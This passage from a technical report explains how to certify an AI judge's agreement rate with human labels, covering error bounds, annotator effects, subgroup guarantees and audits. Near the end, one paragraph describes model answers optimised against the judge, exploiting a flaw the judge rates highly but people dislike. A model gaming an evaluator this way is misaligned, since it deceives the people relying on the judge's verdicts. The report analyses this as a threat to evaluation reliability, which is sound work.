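Real preference data contain both kinds of error. On the Chatbot Arena pairs that Jung and colleagues' cascade accepted, about 90% of annotators agreed with the majority. If the label were one annotator's vote, a judge that always matched the majority would still appear wrong on nearly 10% of pairs, which is almost all the error allowed at α = 0.10.

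More votes also change what the team certifies, from agreement with one person's vote to agreement with a majority. The team may want this, but *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that differences between annotators are not necessarily noise that can be removed.

The number of different people matters as well. If one person labels all 500 pairs, the test certifies agreement only with that person. To certify agreement with a wider group, a team has to draw annotators from that group, ideally a new one for each pair. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that tests on evaluation data need a larger budget once they account for each rater's habits across items. On a toxicity dataset, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20.

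### Research on saving labels

Several papers try to limit the number of human labels needed to check an AI judge, but most measure its reliability over all cases, not only the verdicts it accepts.

*Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, presented by Unell, Dullerud and colleagues at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, gives a bound on the number of human ratings needed to estimate the intraclass correlation coefficient. This coefficient is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the texts rather than from differences between raters or random noise. The paper also compares seven ways of choosing which texts people should rate. The abstract reports up to 41% better precision than random sampling, while the poster reports up to 31% for small budgets.

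Their bound measures how precisely a team has estimated the judge's overall consistency with human ratings. It does not apply to accepted verdicts, because two judges with the same consistency can have very different error rates above a confidence threshold. It also assumes normally distributed ratings and a large sample, whereas the exact binomial bound needs neither.

*Metric Match*, a follow-up from the same group, selects which texts people rate. It draws 20 candidate subsets and keeps the one on which the judge's correlation with other AI models is closest to its correlation with them over the whole collection. Unell and colleagues report that this needs 32.5% fewer annotations than random sampling for the same estimation error, but the estimates are no longer unbiased. A subset chosen this way can't support the guarantee, because the binomial test requires the labelled verdicts to be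 random draws from those the judge would accept.

*Metric Match* also classifies judges as above or below a reliability cut-off for deployment, and does so better than random sampling in 65% of comparisons. This classification doesn't certify a judge, because the cut-off applies to a correlation over all texts and the method doesn't limit the chance of passing a bad judge.

Other work uses the judge to reduce the number of human labels needed. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* combines a small human-labelled sample with judge scores for every case. If the judge's scores explain 40% of the variation in the human scores, the human labels are as useful as about 1.5 times as many labels used alone. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) address related questions about estimating average scores.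 *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling* (Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, 2026) aims to estimate a judge's overall agreement with people from fewer labels.

The same idea could make an estimate of the accepted error rate more precise, if something could predict which accepted verdicts are wrong. The confidence score predicts this poorly once the judge has dropped its least confident verdicts. In the running example, the three score ranges from 0.80 upwards have error rates of 1.7%, 7.8% and 12.2%. These differences explain only about 2% of the variation in errors, so using the score would help about as much as having 2% more labels. A second, stronger judge might predict the errors better.

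### Labels for tuning and labels for certifying

Developers usually also want labels for improving the judge, for example to write its prompt or train its confidence score, but they can't use the same labels to certify a threshold. The binomial test treats the calibration verdicts as a random sample of the judge's future verdicts, but a prompt chosen because it did well on the calibration pairs will usually do worse on new ones.

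Trying several prompts carries the same risk as trying several thresholds. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts, each with 150 accepted verdicts and a true error rate on accepted verdicts just above 10%. Each prompt would pass on about 6% of calibration sets, but if their errors were independent, at least one of the 20 would pass on about 71%.

If the team writes all 20 prompts beforehand, it can reuse the labels by testing each prompt at δ/20. This raises the minimum number of accepted verdicts from 22 to 51. The correction doesn't cover a prompt that the team rewrites after reading the judge's mistakes, because the new prompt depends on the labels.

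Setting some labels aside is simpler and only slightly lowers the chance of passing. If the team in the running example kept 100 of its 500 labels for tuning, it would have about 120 accepted verdicts at 0.90 instead of 150, and its chance of passing would fall from 72% to 69%. Even a small improvement in the judge would make up for that. The labelled examples that Simulated Annotators puts in the prompt also have to come from outside the calibration set, as do the 3,000 training cases for Jin and colleagues' learned score. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) similarly separates the labels used to fit a panel's calibrator from those used to validate it.

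A team doesn't have to be certain that it has tuned the judge in the best way, because a poor choice of confidence score only lowers coverage, provided that the team certifies the threshold on separate labels. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) found that, for image classifiers and a pool of 10,000 cases, it took 68% to 91% of the labels to know which of several confidence scores would perform best if every case had a label. The paper measured performance by the area under the curve of joint error rate against coverage.

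The judge in *EARS* (2026) has to reach a pass mark on human labels, such as 80% accuracy, but this doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on new data. The judge sorts production data for training AI agents, deciding whether an agent can handle a request and, if not, why it should decline. Its developers run it on a human-labelled seed set. If it falls short, a second language model analyses the errors and suggests changes to the judge's instructions. They repeat this until the judge passes and two further revisions bring no improvement. A person reviews the revisions to limit overfitting, but the final accuracy is still measured on the labels that guided those revisions.

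*Trust or Escalate* and *SCOPE*, the papers that develop the guarantees, both calibrate judges on existing preference datasets. Neither reports a developer, evaluation institute or benchmark relying on a certified threshold.

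## What a guaranteed agreement rate promises

The methods' thresholds range from 0.70 to 0.95 on the same 500 labelled pairs, mostly because the methods provide different guarantees. The table compares the methods for α = δ = 0.10.

| Method | Error rate it limits | When the limit holds | Main assumptions | Threshold (coverage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial test with Bonferroni correction | Accepted error rate | In at least 90% of calibration sets | Independent cases; thresholds fixed beforehand | 0.95 (12%) |
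| Fixed-sequence testing, as used by Jung and colleagues | Accepted error rate | In at least 90% of calibration sets | Independent cases; thresholds and their order fixed beforehand | 0.90 (30%) |
| *Conformal Alignment* | Share of wrong verdicts among those selected from a batch, or zero if there are none | On average over calibration sets and batches | Exchangeable cases; no tied scores | 0.80 (48%) |
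| SCOPE, by Badshah and colleagues | Accepted error rate | On average: claimed but not established | Exchangeable cases | 0.80 (48%) |
| Conformal risk control | Joint error rate | On average over calibration sets | Exchangeable cases; a loss that never increases with the threshold | 0.70 (66%) |
| Obvious rule | None | No promise | None | 0.80 (48%) |

Three of the methods choose 0.80, but what a team can claim for that choice depends on the method. With the obvious rule, the team can claim nothing about future cases. With *Conformal Alignment*, it can claim an error rate of at most 10% on average over many batches. SCOPE's theorem would allow a similar claim if the theorem were true.

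### What δ = 0.10 means for a threshold in use

The 90% guarantee from fixed-sequence testing describes the procedure, which chooses a threshold with a true accepted error rate above 10% on at most 10% of calibration sets. It doesn't mean that a judge with a certified threshold of 0.90 has a 90% chance of meeting the target, because the true accepted error rate at that threshold is a fixed number that is either above 10% or not.

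Calibration sets on which no threshold passes count as successes, because a judge that always abstains makes no errors. The share of bad thresholds among those that teams use can therefore be well above δ. Suppose 100 teams each test a single threshold on 150 accepted verdicts. The true error rate on accepted verdicts is just above 10% for 80 of the teams and 5.3% for the other 20. A bad threshold passes about 6% of the time and a good one about 72% of the time, so about 5 bad thresholds and 14 good ones pass. Roughly a quarter of the thresholds in use miss the target, even though only 5 of the 100 teams use a bad one, which is well within δ. To work out the chance that its own threshold is good, a team would need to know how common good judges are, which it can't learn from the calibration set.

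δ doesn't limit the size of a miss either, but large misses are rare. With 150 accepted verdicts, a threshold with a true error rate of 12% passes about 1.1% of the time, and one with a rate of 15% about 0.05% of the time. A bad threshold that passes has therefore usually missed narrowly.

### Repeated recalibration

Each recalibration has a chance of up to δ of producing a bad threshold. If a team recalibrates every month with new labels and δ = 0.10, the chance of at least one bad threshold during the year can be as high as 1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%. The expected number of months with a bad threshold is at most 1.2.

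The need for a correction depends on how much harm a bad month would do. A team that can tolerate a bad threshold one month in ten can keep δ at 0.10. If a single bad threshold would be serious, the team can test at δ/12 each month, which raises the minimum number of accepted verdicts from 22 to 46. A team that doesn't know how often it will recalibrate can use δ/(k(k + 1)) for the k-th recalibration, which is δ/2 for the first and δ/6 for the second. These fractions never add up to more than δ. The twelfth recalibration would use δ/156, and a threshold would need at least 70 accepted verdicts to pass.

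Average guarantees are more useful when a team recalibrates often. A single calibration may use an unlucky sample and leave the error rate above the target. If the team runs conformal risk control every week on fresh labels from the same source, the good and bad samples roughly average out, so its joint error rate over the year should be about 10% or less.

### Agreement over a population of cases

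All these guarantees apply to the accepted cases as a whole. Suppose 90% of the accepted cases are everyday questions, on which the judge agrees with people 96% of the time, and the other 10% are legal questions, on which it agrees 36% of the time. Overall agreement is 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 36% = 90%, so the judge meets a 90% target even though it does worse than a coin toss on legal questions. Users can't see this in its confidence scores, because all of these verdicts cleared the threshold.

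*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in medicine. A doctor gives each patient a range for how far a drug is likely to lower their blood pressure, and the ranges are right for 95% of patients. They could be wrong for every patient under 25 as long as they are right often enough for older patients, so the 95% average would do little to reassure a young patient.

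A guarantee for each patient, or for each verdict, would be better. Barber and colleagues restate a known result that rules this out for numerical outcomes unless one makes assumptions about the data. Without such assumptions, any method that promised 95% accuracy for each patient would have to give ranges of infinite average length for almost every patient.

### The limit for a single verdict

A verdict either matches the human label or doesn't, so the closest result is the one Barber (2020) proved in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* It concerns the probability of a yes-or-no label in a given case. Here, that is the chance that a randomly chosen person agrees with the judge on a particular pair of answers. A team might hope to give an interval for this chance, such as 85% to 95%, and narrow it by collecting more labels.

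Barber proves that the average length of such intervals has a minimum that doesn't depend on the number of labels. To see why, compare two situations:

- People differ at random, and every verdict has a 90% chance of matching the label.
- People never differ. The judge is certain to match the label on 90% of the cases and certain to miss it on the other 10%, which are scattered unpredictably among the rest.

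If no case occurs twice and each has one label, the labelled data look the same in both situations. In the second, the true chance is always 0% or 100%, so valid intervals must usually include one of those values. Since the data don't distinguish the two situations, the method has to give equally wide intervals in the first.

When every verdict has a 90% chance of agreement, Barber's formula gives a minimum average length of 50 percentage points for a 90% confidence interval and 75 points for a 95% interval. A 50-point interval, such as one from 50% to 100%, would be of little use to anyone deciding whether to trust a verdict. The intervals can be short only if agreement is nearly certain. With a 98% chance of agreement for every verdict, the minimum average length of a 90% interval is 10 points.

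The theorem assumes that each individual case has zero probability of occurring. This isn't strictly true of text, but the same pair of long answers to a question will almost never recur word for word. But collecting several votes on each pair would weaken the argument. Two people would disagree on 18% of the pairs in the first situation and on none in the second, so the team could tell from the labels which situation it was in.

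### Guarantees for groups

Barber and colleagues show that even a guarantee that holds only for sufficiently large groups of cases is too demanding. A method that must be 95% accurate in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population can do essentially no better than one that is 99.5% accurate overall.

The difficulty for an AI judge is that "every group" includes groups made up largely of its errors. Suppose 2% of the accepted verdicts are wrong. Put those cases together with enough correct ones to make up 10% of all accepted cases, and the judge has an error rate of 20% in that group. Keeping the rate at or below 10% in every group of this size would require an overall rate of at most 1%. With δ = 0.10, certifying that takes at least 230 accepted verdicts without a single error. (If people differ at random, nobody could define such a group in advance, but one label per case can't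 show that they do.)

Guarantees become practical when the team chooses a limited set of groups beforehand. Barber and colleagues analyse groups such as patients similar to the one a doctor is seeing, and find that how hard the guarantee is to provide depends on how complex the collection of groups is. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) is part of the continuing search for weaker but achievable guarantees.

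For an AI judge, the simplest approach is to give each group its own threshold and its own test. With three groups, such as everyday, legal and coding questions, the team tests each at δ/3. With probability at least 90%, all three thresholds then meet the target. The team has to be able to identify a question's group without a human label in order to choose the right threshold.

This approach would catch the problem with legal questions. About 32 of 50 accepted legal verdicts would be wrong, so the threshold would fail and the judge would abstain on legal questions unless a higher threshold passed.

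The main drawback of testing each group separately is that it needs more labels. If the true error rate is 5% in each group, an 80% chance of passing each test requires labeling about 645 accepted verdicts in total, compared with about 130 for a single test of all cases together. Small groups also need extra sampling. A random sample of 150 accepted verdicts would contain about 15 legal ones, which is too few to pass even without errors. The guarantee for legal questions is again an average, so the judge could still do badly on tax law.

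### What the human label records

A guarantee of human agreement refers to agreement with a particular label. In the experiments by Jung and colleagues, a 90% target means agreement with a majority of annotators on TL;DR, but with a single person on ChatArena and Auto-J.

A verdict counts as correct if it matches the majority of annotators, even if others disagreed. In one example, annotators compared two summaries of a post by an 18-year-old who wanted a credit card. Mistral-7B was confident enough to give a verdict, and its verdict matched the majority, but only 60% of the annotators had chosen that summary.

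If a judge matches the majority on 90% of pairs, and 90% of annotators choose the majority answer, as on the ChatArena pairs that the cascade accepted, the judge agrees with a randomly chosen annotator on about 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pairs. This assumes that annotators agree with each other as often on the pairs the judge gets wrong as on the others. If the judge's errors fall on contested pairs, the figure is somewhat higher. The average can also obscure a minority with consistently different tastes, who may disagree with the judge on most contested pairs.

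Agreement with people also doesn't make a verdict correct. In another of Jung and colleagues' examples, the question is who "Nicola Tesla" is. One answer is "A great electrical engineer", and the other is much longer but refers to Tesla as "she" throughout. Mistral-7B and every annotator preferred the longer answer. The annotators may have valued the extra detail, but the verdict counts as a success under the guarantee, as would any other where the judge and the annotators overlook the same mistake.

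Badshah and colleagues exclude ties from the SCOPE experiments, so their error rates apply only to pairs on which people have a preference. A team that uses the judge on new pairs can't remove the ties, because it doesn't know which pairs people would consider equal. If 10% of the accepted pairs were ties and the judge picked a winner in each, 90% agreement on the rest would be 81% overall, counting ties as errors. Ties may be rare among accepted pairs, since a good confidence score should be low when two answers are equally good.

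In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah and colleagues computed labels from reference answers instead of collecting them from people. They tried three matching rules. Coverage varied a great deal between the rules, but the average error rate stayed within the target under all three. Each rule defines a correct answer differently, so a user who sees only the target won't know which definition applied.

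### Why accepted cases are not a fair sample

Teams often use judges to find out which of two models people prefer. Suppose the judge gives verdicts on 60% of the pairs, and people would prefer model A on 70% of those and on 50% of the rest. A's overall win rate is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62%. A leaderboard that drops the abstentions would show 70%, even if the judge made no errors.

The bias equals the share of abstentions times the difference between the two win rates, which is 0.4 × 20 = 8 percentage points here. It can also change which model wins. If A won 55% of the accepted pairs and 40% of the rest, it would win on the accepted pairs but lose overall, with a win rate of 49%.

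Such differences are likely because a judge tends to accept the pairs that people also find clearer. A model that wins clearly but loses narrowly will look better than it is when the judge drops the close pairs.

Errors among the accepted verdicts add to the problem, because a 10% limit on the error rate doesn't prevent them all from favouring the same model. If the judge named A the winner on 70% of accepted pairs and was wrong on 10%, always in A's favour, people would prefer A on only 60%.

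A modest number of human votes can correct the bias from abstention. If people label 100 randomly chosen abstentions, they can estimate the win rate on abstentions to within about 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. Since abstentions make up 40% of the pairs, this adds only about 4 points to the margin of error of the overall win rate. Without those votes, a 70% win rate on accepted pairs means the overall rate could be anywhere from 42% to 82%.

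### What breaks the assumptions

**A changed judge.** An update to the judge can change its verdicts, its confidence scores or both. Suppose an update in the running example raised every score by 0.20, capped at 1, without changing any verdict. The threshold of 0.90 would then accept all 330 verdicts that previously scored 0.70 or more, and 10.9% of those are wrong. The human labels remain valid because they don't depend on the judge, so the team can repeat the test with the new judge on the same 500 pairs, provided nobody used those labels to improve the judge. The team must still count this as another recalibration when it budgets δ.

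**New models under evaluation.** A new model can change the mix of cases even if the judge stays the same. In the earlier example, legal questions made up 10% of accepted cases, and agreement was 90%. If a new model's answers raised the legal share of accepted cases to 30%, agreement would fall to 0.7 × 96% + 0.3 × 36% = 78%. Jung and colleagues' test on unseen models found no such drop, but both halves of their data came from the same website.

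**Answers optimised against the judge.** Optimising answers to score well with the judge could do more damage than either of these changes. Suppose 2% of a model's answers have some quality that makes the judge confidently rate them very highly, although people dislike them. On ordinary answers, this flaw causes few errors. But if a developer generates 50 answers to each question and keeps the one the judge rates highest, the 50 will include at least one such answer 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64% of the time. The judge would then be confidently wrong on most questions, and a higher threshold wouldn't help. Training a model on the judge's verdicts has a similar effect. Badshah and colleagues list strategic behaviour by models among what can weaken SCOPE's guarantee.

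In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah and colleagues tested a milder change by repeating the judge's web searches about three months later for questions from TriviaQA and HotpotQA, then applying the old thresholds to the new verdicts. Of the pages returned by either the original or the repeated search, on average only 47% appeared in both for TriviaQA and 40% for HotpotQA. Yet the average error rate on TriviaQA rose only from 8% to 9%, still below the 10% target. On HotpotQA, it stayed at 18%, below the 20% target, while coverage fell from 74% to 72%.

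This is encouraging for judges that use web searches. However, the questions, answers, judge and labels all stayed the same, so the result has little bearing on new models or optimised answers. Badshah and colleagues say that changing the task, judge or evaluated model requires recalibration.

### The case for a conditional guarantee

A guarantee is still worth having despite these conditions, because a team that uses a judge without a certified threshold depends on much the same ones. An agreement rate of 83% on a benchmark also applies only to similar cases, models and labels. A cut-off that somebody picked because it sounded strict doesn't come with an error rate. Jung and colleagues observe that without a guarantee, people choose judges by rules of thumb, often taking the strongest and most expensive model available.

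An advantage of the certified threshold is that the team has written down a claim that new labels can refute, such as "at least 90% agreement with a majority of three annotators, on accepted pairs from this source." But people may hear the word "guarantee" and stop checking. When an assumption fails, the judge keeps giving confident verdicts, and its coverage may not change.

### Auditing accepted verdicts

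A team can check a threshold in use by drawing a random sample of recently accepted verdicts and asking people to label those pairs. The annotators should come from the same group as those who labelled the calibration set, and they should not see the judge's verdict, which could influence them.

The exact binomial test works in both directions. It can confirm that the accepted error rate is below the target, or show that it is above. For an audit of 100 verdicts and a target of 10%, the results are:

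| Errors among 100 audited verdicts | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | The error rate is below 10%, with at least 90% confidence |
| 6 to 15 | The audit doesn't settle the question |
| 16 or more | The error rate is above 10%, with at least 95% confidence |

An audit of this size detects large failures more reliably than small ones. If the true error rate has risen to 20%, the audit will find 16 or more errors about 87% of the time, compared with about 43% of the time if the rate has risen to 15%. A judge with a true error rate of 5% has a 62% chance of being confirmed. At five minutes per pair and $15 an hour, the audit would cost about $125, so a team could afford to run one after every change of judge or evaluated model. Repeated audits also need a correction, for the same reason as repeated recalibrations.

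The audit needs fewer assumptions than the original guarantee, which holds for future cases only if they resemble the calibration cases. The audit draws its sample at random from the verdicts it checks, and this alone makes the test valid, even if the evaluated answers were optimised against the judge. The result applies only to the period audited, and the next month's verdicts may be worse.

An audit that uses the same kind of annotators can't reveal errors they share with the judge. The annotators who preferred the long answer about Tesla would probably prefer it again. If a team cares about factual accuracy, it should send some of the audited pairs to people with the time and sources to check the answers.
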